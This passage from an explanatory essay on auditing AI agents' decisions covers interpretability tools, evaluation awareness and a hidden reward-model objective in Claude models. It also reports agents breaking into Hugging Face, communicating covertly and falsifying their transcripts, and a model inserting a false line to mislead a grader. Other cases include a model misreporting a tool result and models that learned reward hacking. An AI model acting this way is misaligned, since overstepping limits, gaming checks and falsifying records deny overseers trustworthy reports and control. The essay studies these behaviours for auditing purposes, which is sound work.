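The reconstruction is less accurate if the description leaves out something important. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, while the verbaliser learns by reward training, with reward −‖h − ĥ‖², where h is the activation and ĥ is its reconstruction. After training, the reconstructions explained 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations. At 70%, the squared error is 30% of what it would be if the reconstructor always guessed the average activation.

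This objective doesn't require the descriptions to be true or even readable. The researchers first trained the verbaliser on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5 so that it would start with readable text, but those summaries may have introduced their own biases. To check whether the two models had developed a private code, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions or translated them into French. This made the reconstructions only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

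The descriptions contain many false details. For a passage about Korean history, a description might name a source that the passage never mentions. Claims about a passage's general theme are more reliable, as are claims that recur across neighbouring tokens. The researchers could establish this only for claims about the input text, because they have no comparable way to check claims about what the model is thinking.

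Each description takes about 500 tokens to write, so reading every token becomes impractical for runs longer than about 10,000 tokens. An auditor of a long-running agent would have to choose which steps to read, perhaps by using agentic attribution first.

### What the descriptions showed in Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used these autoencoders in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. The descriptions mentioned the eventual language well before the reply began. In one case, they mentioned Russian before the user mentioned vodka, and the model still answered in Russian when "vodka" was replaced with "champagne".

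The researchers suspected faulty training data and later found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in its original language. The activations showed that the leaning appeared early, and the training data suggested that it came from supervised fine-tuning rather than reward.

In another test, the model had to use a tool to calculate a sum. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before calling the tool. A separate causal analysis supported this, finding that the early answer influenced the final answer more than the tool's result did. References to deception appeared only at the token where the model misreported the tool's result, and the researchers took these to mean that it had noticed the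 discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive. The early answer seems to have determined the output, while the references to deception may have been incidental.

In a third test, the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 nearly always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. The descriptions from before it answered contained references to the reward, a possible test, and both odd and even responses, with no sign that the model had settled on either.

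To see whether the reward affected the choice, the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description at one token of the system prompt. They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two vectors to the model's activation at that token. The model then gave odd numbers more often than after a random change. Since the edit didn't insert the word "odd", this is good evidence that the model's belief about the reward influenced its choice. However, the behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through the public interface. The reward also came from the prompt, so the test does not show that reward training created a preference for even numbers.

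### Suspicion of a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. This matters to auditors because a model that suspects a test may behave differently than in normal use. In one Anthropic scenario, a model reads emails revealing that an engineer plans to replace it and is having an affair, and researchers check whether it blackmails the engineer. In one run, Opus 4.6 declined, and its reasoning contained no suspicion of a test, but one description of its activations included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

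No one can check the descriptions against what the model actually believes, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether they changed when the model's suspicion should have changed. They sampled 50 tokens from each transcript and counted it as showing awareness if any of the 50 descriptions referred to a test.

By this measure, awareness exceeded 5% in 10 of 16 evaluations. In seven of those, the model never voiced suspicion. Among 50 transcripts of real coding sessions, the measure flagged two, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. When the researchers rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to make them more realistic, measured awareness fell or stayed the same in all 11. Steering the model towards or away from a representation of being tested also moved the measure in the expected direction.

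The percentages themselves mean less than the comparisons. If one description in 1,000 wrongly mentioned a test, and the errors were independent, the rule would still flag

1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 5%

of transcripts. The measure can also miss real suspicion. On the blackmail evaluation, it gave a lower rate than the model's own explicit statements, partly because the 50 sampled tokens rarely fell near those statements. Even descriptions of tokens next to an explicit statement did not mention a test.

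A suspicion is a belief about the situation, and the model may or may not act on it. To find out, researchers have to remove the suspicion and see whether the model behaves differently.

### The Jacobian lens

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) uses a tool called the Jacobian lens to estimate which words an activation makes a model more likely to write, immediately or later.

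A small change to the activation h at layer ℓ and token t affects the final layer's activations at that token and all later ones. A matrix called a Jacobian records the size of each effect. The researchers averaged these matrices over many token positions and 1,000 texts:

J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t], with t′ ≥ t

Multiplying h by J_ℓ and applying the model's usual final step gives a score for every token in its vocabulary. The averaging favours words that the activation would promote in many contexts over words that happen to come next in this one. In the last few layers, though, the lens still mostly shows the word the model is about to output.

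For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.

#### Swapping one concept for another

Each word in the lens has its own vector. To replace "spider" with "ant", the researchers measured how much of each word's vector the activation contained, then exchanged the two amounts:

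h′ = h + (c_ant − c_spider) v_spider + (c_spider − c_ant) v_ant

If the amounts are 5 for "spider" and 1 for "ant", the swap subtracts 4 times the spider vector and adds 4 times the ant vector. The rest of the activation stays the same. After the swap, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

Across 50 questions with an unstated middle step, swapping that step for another produced the matching answer 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in Claude Haiku 4.5. These swaps took effect at earlier layers than swaps of the answer. This suggests that the model used the concept to work out the answer, and that the swaps didn't work simply because the spider vector contains some of the answer "8".

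In another experiment, the model saw a history of choices between A and B that ended in A, was told that the latest outcome had made it happy or sad, and was asked to repeat or switch. The lens showed words such as "repeat" after a happy outcome and "switch" after a sad one. Exchanging these concepts reversed the model's choice in both directions, so the lens had revealed a preference that controlled the output. But the prompt had supplied both strategies, and the model answered immediately, so the experiment does not show whether the preference came from reward training or could have survived a period of reasoning.

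A readable concept may have no effect on the task at hand. The lens showed "Spanish" while Sonnet 4.5 worked with a Spanish passage. After "Spanish" was replaced with "French", the model identified the passage's language as French and named Victor Hugo as a famous author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish.

Gurnee and colleagues suggest that well-practised behaviour, including misaligned behaviour, may bypass the representations that the lens detects. The song agent could therefore have a strong habit of calling tools that an auditor using the lens would not see.

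#### An unvoiced preference

The lens can also detect a conflict between a preference and an output. The researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between options where neither was obviously correct, such as better animal welfare and cheaper food. They then began its response with the option it had rejected. Right after those words, the lens strongly showed "BUT". The signal was much weaker when they began with the preferred option, and in the base model, the version before post-training.

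In 88% of cases, the model then argued for the option it had rejected. An auditor who read only the output would have inferred the wrong preference. Comparison with the base model suggests post-training produced the signal, but post-training combines several methods, so reward may not be the cause.

#### Removing the suspicion

In a blackmail scenario with Sonnet 4.5, the lens showed words such as "leverage" and "threatening" before the model had written anything. It also showed "fake" and "fictional". The model attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs, so "leverage" and "threatening" did not reflect a decision to blackmail. They may have reflected an option the model considered, or just its understanding of the emails.

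The researchers then removed the vectors for 28 words and word fragments associated with tests and fiction. With these removed, the model openly suspected a test in 3% of runs, down from 71%, and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs. Its suspicion had therefore helped prevent blackmail. In most runs it still declined, often on ethical grounds. The removed words included general ones such as "experiment" and "testing", so the edit may have affected more than the suspicion.

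### Tracing an objective to its training

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later had an auditing agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 investigate the model with the hidden objective, and varied the agent's tools. With a natural language autoencoder, the agent could identify the objective without seeing any training data, which earlier tools had not reliably made possible. In a typical success, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, read descriptions of the model's activations, and found references to known reward-model biases. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help.

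The text used to train the natural language autoencoder did not include the documents about reward-model errors. But both halves of the autoencoder started as copies of the audited model, so they already contained information about those errors. A description could therefore reflect information stored in the verbaliser as well as in the activation. One check would be to run the same verbaliser on activations from a version of the model without the objective. The result also depended on the layer, since an autoencoder trained on a later layer described individual biases but not reward models.

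The Jacobian lens gave a similar result. "Reward" and "bias" appeared among the 25 highest-ranked words at the start of the model's responses, even for the question "What is 17 times 23?" They never appeared in a version trained without the objective. Multiplication offers no obvious way to exploit a reward model, so the words seem to reflect a persistent association rather than a decision about that answer. The objective came from a combination of documents, supervised fine-tuning and reward training, so the comparison does not show how much reward training contributed.

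A comparison of four checkpoints comes closer to separating those stages. Gurnee and colleagues studied a model that had learned reward hacking, using 40 ordinary coding prompts. They counted how often words such as "fake", "trick" and "secretly" appeared in the lens at the start of its response:

| Checkpoint | Words related to deception |
|---|---|
| No documents about hacking, no reward training | Almost none |
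| After documents about hacking | Already common |
| After reward training on coding | More common |
| After safety training | Less common, but still present |

Reward training seems to have strengthened a signal that the documents had created. An auditor with only the first and third checkpoints would have attributed the whole signal to reward training. It is less clear that the signal reflects a tendency to deceive, because the lens may partly be detecting which training the model received, as may the activation monitor for reward hacking discussed earlier.

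### The agents that broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two staff members from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the attack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is a rare attempt to infer the motives of agents in a real incident.

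OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate through a shared message board. About 700 later joined the attack. The investigators had over 70,000 messages and files from the board, and about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and full reasoning trace.

#### Inferring the motive

METR concludes that the agents seemed to be attacking mainly to learn how the test's scorer worked, not to steal the answers. The order of events supports this. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test, and they had already found another way to produce the answers before they attacked. But they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject any answer they had obtained improperly, so stealing the answers would not have helped them, while learning about the scorer might have.

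The belief was false. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had not set up such a check, and the agents could have submitted the answers successfully. The agents therefore acted on what they believed about the scorer rather than on how it worked. This resembles reward-seeking as Højmark and colleagues define it, although their test also requires changing the belief and seeing whether the behaviour changes.

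The agents' motive is also separate from how the tendency arose. The investigation didn't cover earlier incidents during training, so its findings don't establish whether reward training made the agents willing to cheat. The Decoder reported that METR has separately called for investigations into how the motives behind such incidents arise from training and deployment.

#### How sure the investigators were

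METR presents its conclusion about motive as a judgement, in part because the records lacked a small share of the agents' communications. The transcripts were also so long that the investigators delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. For instance, the system that sorted the messages had trouble telling attempts to trick the scorer from attempts to tamper with logs, so the investigators combined the two categories.

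The agents had also tried to falsify their own transcripts, because they expected the scorer to read them. About 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated contained falsified passages. All the falsification the investigators saw was small in scale, so it probably didn't change the main conclusion. But the agents had a reason to alter the same records that investigators later used to infer their motives.

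OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. OpenAI also limited the published version to 30 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, so outside readers can check only a little of that evidence. METR says that, apart from the redactions it notes, the report omits nothing important to its conclusions. It also acknowledges that wanting to encourage other companies to allow such investigations affected some judgement calls in the drafting, but it stands by its findings.

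#### A choice spread over many agents

One agent coordinated much of the work by assigning tasks to other agents, which often passed on parts of those tasks. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received assignments that traced back to this coordinator. Because the sample is small, the true share could plausibly be from about 14% to 46%.

If an auditor applied agentic attribution to one of those nine, the largest gain might come from the message containing the assignment. To learn why that message was sent, the auditor would have to repeat the analysis on the sender's record, and perhaps on the record of the agent before it. A full explanation would also have to cover why the recipient accepted the assignment, since it could have ignored the message.

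### Relying on reasoning traces

The Hugging Face investigation relied heavily on reasoning traces. In some of them, agents gave their reasons for joining the attack and recognized that it was outside their assigned task. Investigators might not have been able to tell from messages and actions alone whether those agents had misunderstood the limits of the task.

Traces can mislead the monitors that read them, and they can omit the reasoning that matters. In a training run for Claude Mythos Preview, the instructions prohibited macros, which automate steps in software. The model used one anyway and added the line "No_macro_used=True" to its script. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the model's visible output contained no reasoning about a grader, but that descriptions of its activations did, and referred to the added line as a way to mislead the grader. An auditor with only the text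 could still have caught the false statement by checking the script, but would have had to guess whom the model meant to deceive.

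## What counts as the system's decision

Suppose an auditor applies several of these methods to one request to the song agent. Before the reasoning starts, a probe detects a leaning towards calling set_volume. Forced answers settle on the call halfway through the trace. When the auditor reruns the task 100 times, 60 runs end in the call and 40 in an apology. In the original run the agent made the call, but a program that limits volume changes rejected it, so the volume stayed the same. These results are compatible, but the auditor could draw a different conclusion from each about what the agent decided and when.

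To avoid talking at cross purposes, the auditor can choose a criterion before measuring anything. There are at least five candidates:

1. The emitted action. The decision is the output a that the agent produced in this run.
2. The state at the commitment point. The decision is the option that the agent's forced answer favours from k* onwards.
3. The distribution over repeated samples. The decision is the set of probabilities p(a | x) with which the agent produces each action when it starts from the same situation x.
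4. The controlling state. The decision is a state z inside the run that the action depends on. If a researcher replaces z with the value it takes in runs that end in a different action, and changes nothing else up to that point, the agent usually takes that other action.
5. Reflective endorsement. The decision is the option the agent would choose after a specified procedure R for thinking further about the case and its own earlier reasoning.

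A call could meet any of the first four criteria without being a considered choice, since the agent might have made the same call whichever of its likely traces it wrote.

### Four hard cases

The criteria lead to different conclusions in four versions of the song case. In the first, the agent settles on the call before it reasons, then argues that the user must want more volume. In the second, the agent would have apologised, but a researcher steers it into making the call. In the third, the agent gives the call a probability of 0.6 and the apology 0.4 as it begins its reply, and the random draw produces the apology. In the fourth, the agent makes the call and the surrounding software blocks it.

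| Criterion | Settles early, then rationalises | Steered | 60/40 split | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emitted action | Call | Call | Apology | Call by the model, no action by the whole system |
| Commitment point | Call, before reasoning | Call, once the steered run settles | Nothing until the draw | Call, before the software acts |
| Distribution | Mostly calls | Mostly calls with steering, mostly apologies without | 60% calls, 40% apologies | Depends on whether proposals or results count |
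| Controlling state | The early state, if changing it changes the call | The researcher's vector | A state that fixes the odds but not the result | One state for the proposal, the software for the result |
| Endorsement | Depends on whether reflection exposes the weak argument | Probably an apology, if steering stops first | Possibly either | Call, unless reflection changes it |

An agent that settles on an action early may still depend on its trace when it acts. The loan model, for example, usually followed its trace when the trace and the prompt disagreed. The state that controls an action can therefore include text the model has written as well as its activations. If the auditor changes the early activations and the agent still makes the call, the early preference was readable in those activations but did not control this action.

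The steered run shows why the fourth criterion needs a limit. Steering can push activations further than they would otherwise go, so the auditor has to test z with values that occur in ordinary runs.

Even then, the auditor may not know what the state represents. In *Xeno-Interpretability*, Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers might find a state, measure when it is active and use it to change a model's behaviour, yet have no adequate human concept for its content. Their mathematical argument is that finite descriptions can name only some of the distinctions possible in an idealised space of internal states. They accept that whether trained models use any of the others is an open empirical question. So an auditor of the song agent could meet the fourth criterion without learning whether the state concerned the user's wishes, the tool or something harder to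 name.

In the 60/40 case, the odds belong partly to the software that runs the model. Developers can set a "temperature" T, which makes sampling more or less random. If a single token settles the choice, the adjusted probability of each action is

p_T(a) ∝ p(a)^(1/T)

With the same weights, the agent makes the call 60% of the time at T = 1 and about 69% of the time at T = 0.5, since 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.16) ≈ 0.69. The rate approaches 100% as T approaches zero. A person who tosses a coin has at least chosen to decide by chance, whereas the developers made that choice for the agent.

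Agents that reason at length rarely reach their final action with the odds still at 60/40. More often, the random sampling of words in the reasoning trace leads different runs toward different actions, and each run has its own commitment point. The decision in each run is then clear under the second criterion, while the agent's odds are still 60/40 under the third.

How an auditor records the blocked call depends on where they draw the system's boundary. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young describe how the software around a model parses its text and executes the commands in it, and they add that whether harm follows depends on the outcome, not only on the model's output. An auditor who treats the model alone as the system will record a call, while one who includes the volume limiter will record no action. Both records are accurate, so the auditor has to specify in the report which boundary they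 used.

### Settling a question

The commitment point resembles an idea in the philosophy of action. In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), Michael Bratman argued that an intention is more than a strong desire because it settles what to do. Someone who wants to visit the library tomorrow may still be weighing the visit against other plans. Once she intends to go, she stops asking whether to go, works out how, and rules out conflicting plans. She will reconsider if she learns the library is closed, but not every time something else mildly appeals to her.

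An auditor can therefore look for more than a forced answer that stops changing. If the song agent has settled on the call, it should treat the call as decided in its later reasoning, work on details such as the volume level, and stop drafting an apology. Relevant new facts, but not irrelevant remarks, should be able to reopen the decision.

The maze agent met only part of this standard. It kept working on the route after its preferred move had stabilised, which could be planning or checking, but inserting one claim that another move was correct usually changed its forced answer. Switching may have been reasonable, since the claim was about the facts of the maze, so the agent may already have settled before it read the claim. Even so, the result shows that the commitment point depends on what the agent reads next, and that a preference can last to the end of a trace just because nothing challenged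 it.

Bratman himself raised the main objection to giving intentions such a role. If an agent will drop an intention whenever its reasons change, forming the intention early seems pointless, because the agent could decide when the time comes. If the agent keeps the intention regardless, it may act against its own best reasons. Bratman answered that people have limited time to think and need to coordinate with others and with their own later selves, so they benefit from keeping plans reasonably stable but not irrevocable.

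That answer applies less clearly to a language model on a short task. The song agent has nobody to coordinate with and can draw on its whole trace at every token. It may not need anything like an intention, in which case k* would only mark when its odds changed. The case for intentions is stronger in a task of many steps, since an agent that abandoned its plan at each step would finish little.

### An early signal before a movement

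Neuroscientists have long disputed a similar question about people. In 1983, Benjamin Libet and colleagues asked volunteers to make a simple movement whenever they felt like it, without planning when. They watched a fast clock and afterwards reported the time it had shown when they first felt the urge to move. Electrodes on the scalp recorded the readiness potential, a slow build-up of electrical activity that can begin a second or more before a voluntary movement.

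The build-up of brain activity began at least 300 milliseconds before the reported urge to move. Many people concluded that the brain starts a movement unconsciously and afterwards adds the feeling of intending it. Auditors may be tempted to read an early probe result the same way, as evidence that the tool call was fixed before the reasoning and that the trace was added to explain it.

Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene (2012), in *An accumulator model for spontaneous neural activity prior to self-initiated movement*, offered a different account of the build-up. They modelled the brain's readiness to move as a quantity x that changes in small steps:

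x(t + Δt) = x(t) + [I − k·x(t)]·Δt + noise

The term I is a constant push towards moving, which comes from the instruction to move at some point. The term k·x is a leak that pulls x back down, more strongly the higher x gets. A movement begins when x crosses a threshold.

With illustrative values of I = 0.1, k = 0.5 and a threshold of 0.3, the push and the leak balance at x = 0.2, so x hovers around that level until a random fluctuation carries it over the threshold. Each value of x depends on the one before, so fluctuations last for a while, and x has usually been rising for some time just before it crosses.

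Researchers obtain the readiness potential by lining up recordings at the moment of movement and averaging them. This selects only the fluctuations that reached the threshold. Their average rises smoothly towards the movement, even though similar rises at other times fell back without producing a movement.

Schurger and colleagues tested the account on 16 people. They fitted the model's three parameters (push, leak and threshold) to how long people waited before moving. With the same values, the model also accounted for 96% of the variance in the early part of the average readiness potential.

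They then interrupted the task at random with a click that meant "move now". If the build-up were preparation for a planned movement, it should not appear before a click that nobody could predict. But if x is always fluctuating, people should respond fastest when it is already near the threshold. The fastest third of responses followed a slow shift in the same direction as the readiness potential, beginning well before the click. The researchers excluded the roughly 4% of trials in which people had been about to move anyway. Fast responses also came no later in the trials than slow ones, so growing readiness over a trial does not explain the result.

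On this account, the early signal helps to predict the movement but is not the decision to make it. Schurger and colleagues suggest reserving "decision" for the threshold crossing, which happens about 150 milliseconds before the movement, close to when people report feeling the urge to move. They compare the crossing to tipping the first domino in a row, because a person can still stop the movement afterwards, so the decision in their sense is also distinct from the emitted action.

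The researchers say they have shown only what the readiness potential could be. Electrical activity also becomes less variable before self-initiated actions than before externally triggered ones, which is evidence for a more orderly process. The accumulator model reproduces this difference only with the added assumption that its noise falls before a self-initiated action. Libet's task is also unusual because people have already agreed to move and have no reason to prefer one moment to another.

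The lesson only partly applies to agents. A well-tested probe avoids the selection problem in the readiness potential, because researchers score it on runs that ended in an apology as well as runs that ended in a call, so its predictions are real. But a state can predict the outcome accurately and still leave it open. If 80% of runs with a high early score end in the call, the score is useful, but the other 20% do not end in the call despite the same early score.

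In this model, a trained tendency could be a stronger push. Reward training might raise the push I from 0.10 to 0.12, which would move the resting level of x from 0.20 to 0.24 and make crossings more frequent. Fluctuations would still determine when each crossing happened, so no single crossing would show the effect of training. Nobody has shown that a language model contains such an accumulator, but the maze agent's repeated changes of preference fit one better than they fit a choice fixed at the start.

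### Endorsing a choice

Harry Frankfurt's essay *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) concerns which desires count as a person's own. He describes an unwilling addict who wants both to take a drug and to abstain, and who wants the desire to abstain to prevail. If the addict takes the drug anyway, he acts on a desire he rejects, and Frankfurt holds that he acts against his own will. A willing addict also takes the drug but is content to have the desire that moves him.

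An agent might resemble the unwilling addict if it makes pointless tool calls out of habit but rejects them whenever it reviews its record. To test this, an auditor could show the agent the request, its trace and the call, then ask it to choose again. The auditor would repeat this many times with different neutral wordings, because a choice that changes with the wording is unlikely to be the agent's considered view. If the agent rejected the call in 90% of reviews under every wording, there would be a stable difference between what it does and what it endorses.

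The philosopher Gary Watson raised the main objection in 1975. A desire about one's desires is still a desire, so it isn't clear why it should have special authority. If it needs approval from a third-level desire, that one needs approval too, and the series never ends. Frankfurt had anticipated this problem and argued that a person can commit to a desire so decisively that further levels make no difference. Watson found this arbitrary, because it doesn't explain why the commitment should count for more than the desire it concerns.

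The objection matters in practice for models because the same training can shape both the habit and the review. Howe and Carroll's reward-trained models defended choices that went against their stated principles, and they might well have defended them again in a review. The verdict also depends on R, since an agent could approve a choice after 100 tokens of review that it would reject after 2,000, and there is no natural length at which to stop. With a steered agent, the auditor must also choose whether to keep steering during the review. If the steering vector stays on, the agent may endorse the researcher's choice as its own.

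### When a score is a decision

Courts have had to choose a criterion for what counts as an automated system's decision, though for a different purpose. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, doesn't define "decision", but its Article 22 protects people from decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for decisions that are required for a contract, authorised by EU or national law, or made with the person's explicit consent.

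The leading case is the EU Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023), in case C-634/21. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA uses personal data to estimate, as a score, how likely someone is to meet payments. When she asked for details, it disclosed her score and described its methods broadly, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that its clients made the actual decisions about contracts.

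The Court rejected that division. According to the German court that referred the case, banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the applicant's score was low. The CJEU held that calculating a score that plays such a determining role is itself a decision under Article 22. The judges also saw a gap in the law if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. The agency would then owe the applicant no explanation of the score, and the bank generally couldn't give one because it doesn't know how the agency calculated it.

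The legal blog Verfassungsblog (2023) observed that the result depends on a finding of fact about how lenders use the score. If lenders ignored the score, the same number from the same formula would not be a decision, so nobody could tell whether it counts as one by examining the formula alone.

To test whether low scores cause refusals, an auditor would also want to know how often banks would refuse the same applicants if only their scores were better. Even if banks refuse 98% of applicants with low scores, they might have refused most of them anyway because of their income. The Court didn't need to make this comparison because the question it was interpreting already assumed that lenders "draw strongly" on the score.

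#### Later rulings

Later cases have mostly concerned what people can learn about a score and what they have to prove first. In February 2025, the Court of Justice required explanations of automated decisions to be precise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible, but did not list what they must contain, according to vzbv, the German federation of consumer organisations. datenschutz notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe* reports that in September 2025 the Austrian data protection authority barred the credit agency KSV1870 from calculating and passing on one complainant's scores for automated decisions without consent.

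German courts then had to decide how a rejected customer could prove that a score had been decisive. In *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025), the regional court LG Bayreuth presumed that a score was decisive whenever the client had paid for the agency's services, unless someone showed otherwise.

Germany's Federal Court of Justice set its own rule on 21 October 2026, in four cases against SCHUFA. It overturned judgments from Dresden that had ordered the agency to disclose more about its calculations. Berliner Zeitung's *Schufa-Urteil* (2026) explains that the Dresden court had not established whether any of the scores had decisively influenced a contract. But the federal judges eased the burden of proof. If SCHUFA sent a score to a company and a refusal soon followed, courts will presume that the score was decisive.

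In *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*, the Berlin lawyer Beata Hubrig (2026) compares the transmitted score to lightning and the refusal that follows to thunder, because the score is presumed to have caused the refusal. She welcomes this presumption but objects that people can now learn how the factors are weighted only after the score has harmed them. Martin Baumann of the privacy organisation noyb makes a similar complaint in Berliner Morgenpost's *Schufa*. The cases concerned an older scoring method, but Hubrig expects the rule to reach other systems, such as automated insurance scoring. She also expects a new German provision on scoring, due to take effect on 20 November 2026, to keep the same threshold.

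The presumption is a sensible way to assign the burden of proof, since a rejected applicant can't see how the bank made its decision. But it is a weak way to find causes, for the same reason that a readiness potential before a movement doesn't prove that the brain had already decided to move. An auditor who can rerun an agent has less reason to rely on timing.

None of these rulings concerned a language model agent, but their reasoning fits the blocked call. Suppose an agent proposes refunds and a clerk approves 99% of them without checking. The proposal then largely determines the outcome, and treating it as only preparatory would leave the customer with the same gap in protection. If the clerk examines each proposal and rejects a third, the case for calling the proposal a decision is much weaker.

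### Does "decision" only summarise behaviour?

On a deflationary view, the search for the agent's real decision is a mistake. "The agent decided to call the tool" is shorthand for a pattern in what it does, and once an auditor has described the pattern, there is no further fact to find. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young define goals similarly, saying that a system has a goal if attributing that goal to it helps predict how it tends to behave. The view is attractive here because it explains how five reasonable criteria can give different answers about the song agent without any of them being false.

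However, auditors need to know what an agent will do in conditions they haven't tested. If one agent never makes the call, and another makes it but is always blocked by a limiter, their speaker logs will match only until the operator removes the limiter.

A deflationist can answer that blocked proposals are behaviour too, and so is whatever the agent would do without the limiter. That seems right, but the summary then covers behaviour that nobody has observed. The auditor needs a reason to extend the pattern from tested cases to untested ones, and a controlling state can provide one. If the state that drives unsuitable volume calls is also active when a user asks about the heating, the auditor has reason to expect unsuitable calls there and can test for them. So the deflationist may be right about what the word means, but internal evidence still improves the auditor's predictions.

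### Choosing a criterion for the purpose

To assign responsibility, it is best to start with the action that took effect and work back to whichever output, person or company largely determined it, as the Court did with SCHUFA. In the steered case, this leads to the researcher. In the 60/40 case, it leads to whoever deployed an agent with a substantial chance of making the wrong call, and bad luck in a particular run does not excuse them. Whether the agent would endorse the action on review matters little here, because a customer who lost money through a bad transfer is no better off if the agent would reject it.

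Whether an agent settled on its decision before reasoning does matter for the explanation a company owes a customer. If the agent had already settled on a refusal, and no likely reasoning trace would have changed it, the trace had no effect on the result. Giving the customer that trace as the reason for the refusal would misinform them, even if every sentence in it were true.

The distribution of actions is the natural criterion for predicting behaviour in familiar conditions. A single action is one sample from that distribution, and even if the agent makes a call in 60 of 100 runs, the 95% interval for its call rate is about 50% to 70%. The controlling state is more useful when conditions change, because it can show which changes matter. The commitment point has a narrower use in estimating how late a monitor can intervene before the agent's preference has usually settled.

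To judge what training did, an auditor has to compare distributions from the audited agent and its reference model. Suppose reward training has raised the rate of unsuitable calls from 40% to 60%. A single run of each model would produce the same action 48% of the time, so comparing single outputs would reveal almost nothing. The auditor would need just under 100 runs of each model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Comparing controlling states could then help show where in the run training has its effect. A difference in commitment points alone would show that training changed when the agent commits, which could happen without changing how often it makes the call.

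Endorsement is also useful here, despite Watson's objection, because the auditor can compare the two models' reviews without treating either as authoritative. Suppose the reference model rejects unsuitable calls in 90% of reviews. If the trained agent rejects them in 88%, training has changed its habit but barely changed its standards, so having the agent check its own calls might correct most of the errors. If it rejects them in only 30%, training has affected its reviews too, and the same check would let most of the bad calls through.
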